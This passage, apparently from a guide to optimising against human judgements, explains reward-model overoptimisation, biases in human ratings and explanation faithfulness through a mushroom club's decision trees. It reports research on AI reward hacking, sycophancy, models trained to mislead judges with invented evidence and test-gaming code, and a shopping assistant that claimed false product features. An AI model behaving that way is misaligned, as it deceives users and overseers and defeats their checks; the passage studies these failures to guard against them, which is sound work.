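If the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, a very high prediction is evidence of a large error and almost no evidence of quality. For a candidate with a prediction of 10, if quality and error are both normal, an even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a quality of 0 and an error of 10. If quality is still normal but the probability density of an error of size x falls only as 1/x³, a quality of 0 and an error of 10 is more than 30,000 times as likely as the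 even split.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved the general result for a search that accepts only candidates whose predicted quality is above a cut-off. If the prediction errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true quality, the average quality of the accepted candidates falls back to that of a random candidate as the cut-off rises. If the errors have a light tail and are independent of quality, average quality keeps rising with the cut-off, without limit if quality has no upper bound.

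The researchers examined the scores of two reward models. The larger model's scores on 16,000 chatbot responses looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests that the errors also have light tails. But the favourable result also requires errors to be independent of quality, and the researchers doubt that real errors are. They note that a bounded score would prevent the catastrophic case. The club could limit its predictions to the range of its rating scale, so that no tree has a predicted score above 100.

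### How more searching makes the result worse

A modest error can also turn a search harmful if it favours a bad candidate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with a text generator that has only three possible outputs:

| Output | How often it appears | True acceptability | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
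| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Anyone who tests this predictor on ordinary outputs will mostly see A and B, which it ranks correctly. But its favourite is C, the worst of the three. If a program draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, the averages are:

| Outputs drawn | Predicted score | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
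| 64 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

With four draws, the program usually finds A. With 64, it has a 73% chance of drawing C at least once, and it always keeps C when it does. The predicted score never falls, so the program cannot detect the problem from its own numbers.

### Endless volleys in Pong

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version of this loop that developers later scaled up to train chatbots. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip. An ensemble of three neural networks learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained a program to raise the predicted score. The human comparisons, the training of the networks and the reinforcement learning all ran at the same time.

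With 700 human answers, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in the robot tasks. The Atari games used 5,500 answers, with mixed results. Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds, so a run needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of the program's behaviour. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips by giving 900 answers themselves, in under an hour.

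They then tested asking all the questions at the beginning, using computed answers in place of human ones. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. The predictor had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and the program maximised that part.

To fix this, they spread the questions over the whole run at a falling rate. Each time the total number of training steps doubled, people answered about half as many questions per step. The predictor therefore learned quickly at the start but still received some answers about the behaviour that emerged later.

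### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues wanted to know when the decline begins. Human answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons instead. They trained smaller predictors, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised against a small predictor and scored the results with the large model.

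With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in true quality:

best of n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the predictor's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / (2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where the optimiser chooses from about 150 responses and the gain is 1. With 60,000 responses, the gain falls to about 0.66. Gao and colleagues had chosen the form of this curve using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it still fit the data when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

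Larger predictors and more comparisons both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, predictors of every size did little better than chance. This figure applies to neural networks that judge chatbot responses, not to a Gaussian process like the club's. A larger chatbot did not overoptimise more than a smaller one.

Training a chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate predictor, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

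### How far can a given number of judgements take a search?

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

Once K passes ln M, further optimisation brings no more gain and risks exploiting errors. For best-of-n selection, K is about ln n − 1, so the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Extra comparisons raise the limit slowly. Going from 100 to 10,000 comparisons doubles ln M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

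The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges, up to 300,000 comparisons, and predictors with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The theory behind it assumes that the candidates' qualities are independent, so judging one tree would give no information about a similar tree. A club with a good description of its trees might therefore do better than the formula implies. The formula also gives a rate of growth rather than an exact stopping point.

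Results don't always rise and then fall under overoptimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a predictor that overrates every candidate by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so searching harder does no harm. With other errors, searching can make results worse from the start or bring no benefit. In one case the paper reports, a rewritten prompt raised a score for the quality of a program's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected words, but the program became no more precise at identifying defects.

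### Why asking again helps

New judgements correct the predictor where the search has arrived. Frequent updates were one reason for the online algorithm's gains at Google DeepMind. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new predictor for each, the gain rises by:

β × d × ln k

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so the first few rounds help the most. Additional rounds do not change α in the formula, so they do not remove the ordinary selection error.

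*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of training a small chatbot, with a 7-billion-parameter model making the judgements in place of people. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains faded after three rounds. Fitting each new predictor to the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the chatbot from its original version in each round was reliable but limited how far it could improve. Chatbots that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

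### When the optimiser shapes its own predictor's data

Asking again can also fail, because the optimiser decides which candidates people see. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe the feedback loop:

1. The predictor overrates some candidates that people have rarely judged.
2. The optimiser produces more of them.
3. The next judgements therefore come mostly from this group.
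4. The new predictor may correct those scores, but by then the optimiser has moved towards other candidates that the predictor overrates.

Suppose members like trees with about 12 nodes best, and the club's predictor is a straight-line function of node count. Fitted to trees with 5 to 10 nodes, the line slopes upwards, so the optimiser builds trees with about 60 nodes. Members dislike the largest of these most. If the club refits the line to the new trees alone, it slopes downwards, and the optimiser builds the smallest trees it can. A straight line has no peak in the middle, so the search never settles on 12 nodes.

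Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse. They derive what an optimiser would maximise if it took account of its effect on the next predictor. The result is the predicted score plus a second term, which ordinary training ignores. For ratings, a simplified version of that term is:

correction = −(predicted score − true score) × sensitivity

The sensitivity is how strongly a judgement of this candidate would change its own predicted score. Overrated candidates lose points and underrated ones gain them. Nobody knows the true scores during a real search, so the researchers also propose a version that uses the two latest predictors:

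adjusted score = current prediction + γ × (current prediction − previous prediction)

Suppose the latest update lowered one tree's predicted score from 80 to 72 and raised another's from 68 to 70. With γ = 1, the adjusted scores are 64 and 72, so the second tree ranks higher. A candidate whose score has just fallen was probably overrated before the update and may still be overrated.

A controlled experiment used a known target in 10 dimensions and a small neural network as the predictor. Ordinary training moved towards the target at first and then drifted away, while training with the first correction, using the true scores, reached it. Without any correction, a larger network largely prevented the collapse, and so did keeping all earlier judgements. Keeping the latest 500 judgements instead of the latest 50 did not reliably help.

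The language-model experiment was small. Llama-3.2-1B, a chatbot with about 1 billion parameters, wrote eight short responses to each of 500 prompts and learned from the one with the highest adjusted score. Another copy of the same model replaced the human judges. The researchers then compared the trained chatbots' answers to 817 questions designed to test truthfulness, with a larger language model as the judge:

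| Correction | Wins against ordinary training | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| With access to the judge's true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| From the two latest predictors | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The larger gain is hard to interpret because that version used the judge's preferences about every response while choosing, and a real search could not collect that many judgements. The judge also preferred responses that the original chatbot was likely to produce, so the correction may have worked partly by keeping the chatbot close to its starting point. The practical version's advantage is small and comes from a single training run. For now, the experiments support keeping all judgements and using a flexible enough predictor more strongly than they support the new correction.

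### Controls and their costs

The most common control is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The optimiser maximises the predicted score minus a constant times the KL divergence from that model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping early and gave no better quality at a given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

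The penalty can fail if errors have heavy tails. Suppose the chance that the starting model's response has a predicted score above t is 1/t². Raising that chance to 1/t adds more than one point to the average predicted score, but the resulting divergence from the starting model is only 0.036 at t = 100 and 0.0008 at t = 10,000. The optimiser can therefore greatly increase the average predicted score with almost no penalty by very rarely producing a response with an enormous error, while leaving nearly all its responses unchanged.

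A strong penalty also stops the search from finding good candidates that the starting model rarely produces. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that some existing bonuses for exploring unfamiliar responses have no effect when combined with the usual KL penalty, and that under related penalties they favour familiar responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also argues that penalties on the probability of each word restrict a chatbot too much. Its method instead penalises responses whose internal representation in the predictor lies far from those of the starting model's responses. Responses that exploited the predictor were outliers on this measure, although GPT-4 rather than people had identified them.

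Pessimistic scores subtract uncertainty instead of adding it:

pessimistic score = prediction − κ × deviation

In the earlier example, the tree that members rated had a prediction of 66.0 with a deviation of 4.5, and the unjudged tree near it had 64.1 with a deviation of 6.1. With κ = 1, their pessimistic scores are 61.5 and 58.0. Pessimistic scores favour candidates that people have already judged, so the club would learn little if it used them for every decision. It can use an upper confidence bound to choose which trees to ask members about and a pessimistic score to choose which one to adopt.

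An ensemble allows a similar precaution. If five predictors score one explanation 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2, and another 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6, the first has the higher average but the second has the higher minimum. Choosing by the minimum requires running all five predictors. It protects against errors that only some of them make, but not against errors they share, which were common in Gleave and Irving's ensembles.

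Importance weighting adapts old human judgements to a search that now produces different outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) refits the predictor several times during training without collecting new judgements. It weights each old comparison by how much more probable its two responses have become. If one response is now three times as probable and the other twice as probable, the comparison counts six times as much.

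With a larger model in place of people, three stages of this method raised a small chatbot's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%. But the researchers also changed the penalty to measure distance from the previous stage's model rather than from the original model. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the improvement did not need the weights.

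A few comparisons can also dominate the fit. If one comparison out of 100 has a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 1, the set contains about as much information as 8.5 equally weighted comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues avoided this by raising every weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.014. This makes the fit more stable but removes most of the correction. The method also requires the starting model's probabilities for every judged response. A club whose trees came from various sources would not have these probabilities.

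*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) presents a predictor that uses the chatbot's internal states to adapt during training. Its example of overoptimisation involves a predictor that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Like importance weighting, adapting the predictor in this way adds no new information about what people want.

### When to stop and ask again

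The club should worry when predicted scores keep rising but new scores from its members do not. Some gap between the two is normal, because picking the candidate with the highest predicted score produces one even in a search that is working well.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows how early this can happen. A language model trained on legal questions had these results at three early checkpoints, with accuracy measured on 84 questions that the training did not use:

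| Training step | KL divergence | Predicted score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

The divergence was still tiny, so a limit on it would probably not have stopped the training in time. By the end of the run, the model's answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 questions, it got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes.

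The club could run a similar check after every round. Each of its 10 members would compare the tree the search started from with each of the five trees that have the highest predictions, making 50 choices in total. If the members preferred the new trees in 70% of these choices, the standard error would be about 6.5 percentage points, or more if their answers are not independent. The club could then notice a fall from 70% to 50%, but not one from 70% to 65%.

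A reasonable rule is to stop when the members' preference for the new trees has not risen for two rounds but the predicted scores have. The club then goes back to the trees from the round its members liked best and refits the predictor to all the answers, including those about the disappointing trees. If the next round brings no improvement, the club should use its remaining answers to compare the best trees it already has. These checks work only while members can recognise a bad tree, so they cannot catch trees that both the members and the predictor wrongly rate highly.

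## Systematic errors in people's judgements

The mushroom club can find its predictor's mistakes by comparing predictions with new answers, but this won't reveal mistakes that its members share. If members overrate every explanation written in a confident tone, collecting more answers of the same kind only measures that preference more precisely, and a predictor that matched their answers perfectly would overrate those explanations too.

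A search magnifies an error that all the judges share, just as it magnifies a predictor's error. Suppose the true quality of the club's explanations is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and one explanation in ten has a confident tone that adds 1 point to every member's judgement. The confident explanations are no better than the others, but one of them ranks first 34% of the time among 10 explanations, 53% among 100 and 70% among 1,000.

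Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact rule for choosing the highest-scoring of n chatbot responses:

change in the share of responses with a trait = n × covariance(trait, rank^(n − 1))

Here the trait is 1 if a response has it and 0 if not, and the rank is the share of ordinary responses that score no higher. With n = 100, the value in the second position is 0.37 for a response at rank 0.99 and 0.00003 for one at rank 0.9. A trait therefore spreads if it is common among the very best-scoring responses, whatever its average score.

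They studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of n responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

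### Errors from the session

Some errors come from the way a session runs, and the club can check for each of them by adding a few questions.

| Error | What happens | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Order | members favour the tree on one side | show the same pair with the sides swapped |
| Anchoring | the first few trees set the standard for the rest | start different members with different trees |
| Fatigue | late answers become careless | repeat some early questions near the end |
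| Practice | members get faster with every tree | time the first tree again at the end |
| Changing standards | a tree gets a lower rating once members have seen better ones | include the same reference tree in every round |
| Circular preferences | members prefer A to B, B to C and C to A | ask about all three pairs in some groups of three |

In an ordinary survey, shuffling the questions turns most of these errors into random ones. A search can't shuffle everything, because the trees in round 8 depend on the answers in round 7. Members are always more practised, more tired and used to better trees by the time they judge the later ones, so a trend in their answers may come from changes in the members rather than in the trees.

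A fixed reference tree helps to separate changes in the members' standard from changes in the quality of the trees. Suppose members give the reference tree 60 points in round 1 and 50 in round 8. The best tree of round 1 got 65, and a new tree gets 62 in round 8. The search appears to have gone backwards if we compare the raw ratings, but the new tree is 12 points above the reference and the old one was only 5 above it. This correction assumes that the members' standard has changed by the same amount for every tree.

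*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) recommends comparisons over ratings partly because of drift and anchoring. A comparison cancels any shift that affects both trees equally, but it doesn't help if members wanted short trees at first and now want informative ones. Ou and colleagues point out that preference-based optimisers assume preferences don't change in this way. Their own optimiser included the current best result in each comparison, which links one round to the next. But the current best changes during a search, so it can't replace a fixed reference.

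Order effects seem to be small when people compare texts. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual responses, repeated 10% of the comparisons with the options swapped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), people's preferences for the first and second responses differed by 5.1%, but stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Randomizing the order of the responses would have ruled that out.

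People may also remember a pair they have already judged, so *FiRE* (2026) tested only AI judges for order effects. The club can avoid the problem by showing half its members A on the left and the other half B on the left.

Repeated questions measure how steady the answers are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people compared the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of the 29 where they had first called one response "slightly better". If each answer matches a lasting preference with probability r, and the errors are independent, then:

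agreement = r² + (1 − r)²

An agreement of 68% gives r = 80%, and 17 out of 29 gives about 71%. Most comparisons late in a search are close, so the club should expect r to be around 71%.

A judge can give consistent answers that are still wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes an AI judge that scored 0.992 for consistency on repeated questions but had one of the strongest order biases in the study, because it kept favouring the same position. A club member who always picks the tree on the left would also pass a repeat test, unless the club swapped the trees' positions.

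Someone who answers at random gives circular preferences in a quarter of all groups of three, on average, so a few circles among closely matched trees aren't a concern. If the same circle appears when the club asks again, members are probably using a different criterion for each pair, and a single score can't represent what they want.

A fluent explanation of a choice is poor evidence of a firm preference, so asking people to explain their choices is a weaker check than it seems. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses and then justified each choice. Four times per person, the justification page secretly displayed the rejected response as the chosen one. People failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the response they had rejected. This doesn't show that the original choices were random,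 because the justification page didn't show the two responses side by side.

Wu also tested which wrong answers do the most harm, by reversing 30% of the labels in a set of human preferences and training reward models on the result. Reversing the closest pairs changed 40% of the smaller model's preferences, while reversing the clearest pairs changed 23%. An order effect or a tired member is also most likely to decide the answer on close pairs.

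### Errors from the panel

A panel's ratings can misrepresent the club's even if every judge answers carefully. Suppose 70% of the club are beginners, who would rate a tree 40, and 30% are experienced foragers, who would rate it 80. The club's average is 52. If nine of the ten judges are foragers, the panel's average is 76, and asking the same ten people more questions won't bring it closer to 52.

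The club could weight each group by its share of the membership, which gives 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52. But if the panel has only one beginner, 70% of the result depends on that person, and if it has none, there is no beginners' score to weight. Recruiting enough people from each group at the start is better.

Even a perfectly representative panel leaves open how to combine the answers. Suppose 60% of the club mildly prefer tree A and 40% strongly prefer tree B:

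| Group | Share of the club | Rating of A | Rating of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 60% | 70 | 60 | A |
| Foragers | 40% | 20 | 80 | B |
| Whole club | 100% | 50 | 68 | A, by 60 to 40 |

More club members choose A, but B has the higher average rating. Collecting more answers makes both results more certain but doesn't resolve the disagreement between them. The Bradley-Terry model turns the 60-to-40 vote into a score gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.4, so the predictor treats the trees as nearly equal. It would do the same if every member were almost indifferent, but here two in five find A almost unusable.

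Ratings show how strongly people prefer one tree to the other, but they can only be compared between groups if a 60-point gap means the same to a forager as to a beginner. They also reward exaggeration, since a forager can help B win by giving A a zero. Choices are harder to exaggerate, but they don't show how strong a preference is. If the club must adopt a single tree and a bad one could poison somebody, the foragers' rating of 20 for A should count for a lot. If the tree is for a quiz night, the majority's choice may be good enough. The club could also hand out both trees and let each group use its favourite, which raises the average rating to 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 80 = 74.

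Choices do reveal strength when nearly everyone agrees. Shapira and colleagues show that, under the Bradley-Terry model, a kind of response can win most of its comparisons and still get the lower average score. Suppose long explanations win 60% of the votes in nine pairings out of ten and 1% in the tenth. The average of the log-odds is:

0.9 × ln(0.60 / 0.40) + 0.1 × ln(0.01 / 0.99) = −0.09

The single overwhelming defeat outweighs nine narrow wins, so the short explanations score higher.

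A club can't see any of this in an overall average. Wu cites research in which people's preferences diverged on more than 30% of examples for systematic reasons. The club should record which group each judge belongs to, offer answers such as "much better" and "slightly better", and look at each group's results before combining them.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

People can tell whether an explanation convinces them, but they usually can't tell how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the first quality plausibility and the second faithfulness. They argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

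The club's decision trees are an exception because a member or a simple program can compare a written explanation with the tests the tree used, which nobody can do with a neural network. For example, they could spot the mismatch if the explanation were "poisonous, because it smells foul" but the tree had reached that leaf by testing spore colour.

Measuring how well people perform with an explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached those answers.

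*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between how much a reasoning step affects a language model's answer and how well people think the step supports that answer. The paper's method removes the content of one step from the model's parameters and records how far the probability of its answer changes. The size of this change had a correlation of 0.15 with people's ratings, which rose to 0.27 when the researchers left out steps whose removal had made the answer more probable.

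Human ratings may also not reflect changes in faithfulness. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) trained language models to make their explanations more consistent with their decisions. The average plausibility rating went from 2.92 to 2.88 out of 3. Only three graduate students rated the explanations, but more raters could hardly have shown an improvement because the average was already so close to the maximum.

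In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often people notice bad reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a description of a moral situation, an AI model's verdict and the model's reasoning. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and put a single type of error into the rest.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
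|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People's trust in an explanation correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict (0.82). A confident tone cut the odds that they reported an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone, but didn't change their agreement or trust. A club that asked its members only how much they trusted an explanation would miss that effect. Errors are unusually hard to confirm in moral questions, so people may do better with mushrooms, where they can look at the specimen.

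If an optimiser raises plausibility alone, it has no reason to prefer a faithful explanation to a well-written false one. The club should therefore run automatic tests of faithfulness alongside the ratings. Which test suits depends on the kind of explanation:

- For highlighted words or features, a program can delete the highlighted parts, which should change the model's decision, and then keep only those parts, which should preserve it. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this assumes each part contributes independently.
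- For a written list of reasons, a program can change one factor at a time and measure the effect on the decision. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares these effects with the factors that the explanation mentions.
- For step-by-step reasoning, a program can insert a mistake into one step. If the final answer never changes, the model probably wasn't relying on the steps.
- For any explanation that describes how a model decides, another model can try to predict its decisions on similar cases, with and without the explanation.

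Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used the prediction test on 18 language models that explained their own decisions about patients, employees and moral dilemmas. The new cases came from real datasets and usually differed from the original in one or two features. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

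If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. Poché and colleagues found that a model can often predict decisions by solving the task itself. Subtracting the accuracy without the explanation removes much of this problem.

The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about the models' behaviour. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was not to swerve, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, its answer changed to swerving.

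No single test settles whether a model's reasoning is faithful. On one set of science questions, inserting mistakes marked 16% of a Llama model's reasoning as faithful, while the unlearning method marked 40%. For another model and dataset, the figures were 50% and 22%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses several tests to re-examine reasoning that a hint-based test had classed as unfaithful, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. In a search, the club could set a minimum score on each of two tests, as it did for accuracy, and use members' ratings to choose among the explanations that pass both.

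### More convincing without being more correct

A search guided by human approval can make wrong answers harder to recognise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training. One task was to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a computer program.

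The 35 people who judged the answers to questions were mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and had three minutes for each. Ten students with Python programming experience judged the programs. They had 10 minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Each task used 250 questions, and no judge saw the same question twice.

The researchers trained the question-answering model with either a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences or one fitted to judgements of the same kind of task. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. A pilot had shown that people mostly rely on a few simple tests.

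| Training signal | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With general preferences it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a later theoretical analysis. People's overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, but not because they tried less hard. They spent slightly longer on the programs after training and wrote slightly more tests.

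The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer, whereas the original model had often contradicted itself. The programs became harder to read, so people relied on running tests, and the programs had become good at passing simple tests. In one case, a wrong program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

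Wen and colleagues also trained comparison models on true correctness. These models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong, which suggests that the problem came from the training signal rather than from training in general. The models were small, and the judges had strict time limits. Judges with more time, such as a mushroom club that spends an evening on one explanation, might make fewer mistakes, but few clubs would do this for each of 500 explanations.

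### OpenAI's April 2025 update

Much the same thing happened in April 2025 in a product with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable responses.

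Before the launch, the automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned with tone and style, and no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' response and completed the release on 25 April. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

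A larger trial would probably not have helped, because the trial measured whether users liked the responses, and the new reward had trained the model to produce responses that users liked. The testers' doubts were useful because the testers were asking a different question, whether the model was behaving as OpenAI intended. This is one company's account of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes.

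Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when people rate responses to their own questions, as ChatGPT's users do, because people who hold a false belief tend to favour a response that is consistent with it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, the club should have members judge explanations of mushrooms that other members tried to identify.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

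Expert judges can help, but experience alone is not enough. OpenAI's testers noticed something that the trial missed, and OpenAI now says it will block a launch over such doubts even when the measurements look good. The judges in Wen and colleagues' study were experienced but still approved up to 70% of the wrong answers. That study didn't compare judges of different ability, so it doesn't show how much better specialists would do. A forager's knowledge of mushrooms also isn't enough for them to judge whether an explanation is faithful to a neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg cite evidence that even experts trust such explanations too much.

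Judges can also get help from evidence or tools, such as a second model that criticises the answer, two models that debate it, or a program that writes tests. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on this kind of help has not tried it on errors that mislead people. The programmers in their own study could run tests, but faulty programs from the trained model still passed. A tool helps most if it checks something the search hasn't already learned to satisfy. The club could show members the confirmed identity of each mushroom before they rate the explanation, which would stop them from rewarding a persuasive argument for the wrong species but wouldn't reveal a false reason for the right one.

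Judging outcomes instead of first impressions has the best experimental support. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from a larger language model playing a customer. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer found out whether the purchase met a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. They then tested both versions with 200 people.

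| Result with people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The true value is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and 1 for buying the cheapest product that meets the requirement. Before people learned the outcome, they rated the two assistants almost the same, so collecting more immediate ratings would not have identified the better one. The assistant trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

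The experiment shows that feedback after the outcome can correct this kind of deception when the outcome is quick and easy to verify. The outcomes were simulated, and the participants weren't spending their own money. For a mushroom guide, the equivalent would be to record whether members correctly identified the mushrooms in the next basket, which takes longer than asking whether they liked the explanation.

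A team that knows which trait its judges overrate can also subtract a penalty for it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to a trained model that stops it from agreeing with false beliefs more often than it did before training. This amounts to lowering the score of every response that agrees with a false belief. They didn't test this penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy. The penalty needs a program that can recognise agreement, including implied agreement. Strong optimisation can exploit that program's mistakes too.

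## Testing the chosen candidate on new judgements

The club's search ends with a tree that the predictor rates highly and that the members who steered the search seem to like. This doesn't show that the search worked, because it used the predictions and those members' answers to pick the tree. Other people have to judge whether the tree is better than one the club could have had without a search.

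### Planning the test before the search

Before the search begins, the club should work out how many judgements the test needs and reserve that many. Otherwise the search will tend to use the whole budget, because there is always another tree to ask about.

The test needs judges who took no part in the search. The members who steered the search may find the winning tree easy because they have read many others with a similar layout. They may also have steered towards tastes that the rest of the club doesn't share. If the tree is meant for only one person, that person has to be the judge, but can still compare the trees without knowing where they came from, as Virgolin and colleagues' students did with formulas. The mushrooms should be new too, since a tree that won because people classified eight particular mushrooms quickly may be slower to use on others.

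Neither the judges nor whoever hands out the forms should know which tree the search produced. The club can draw all the trees in the same style, remove names and file numbers, and randomise which tree appears on the left. Position and familiarity can both affect judgements. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in one voting format on a website that ranks chatbots, voters favoured the response on the left. They also favoured chatbots from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

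The club can use each set of test judges only once. If it sees a disappointing result, changes the tree and asks the same people again, their answers have become part of the search.

The winner should face three rivals:

| Rival | How the club finds it | What it means if the winner is better |
|---|---|---|
| Best tree by proxy | take the smallest tree above the accuracy threshold | asking people found something that counting nodes missed |
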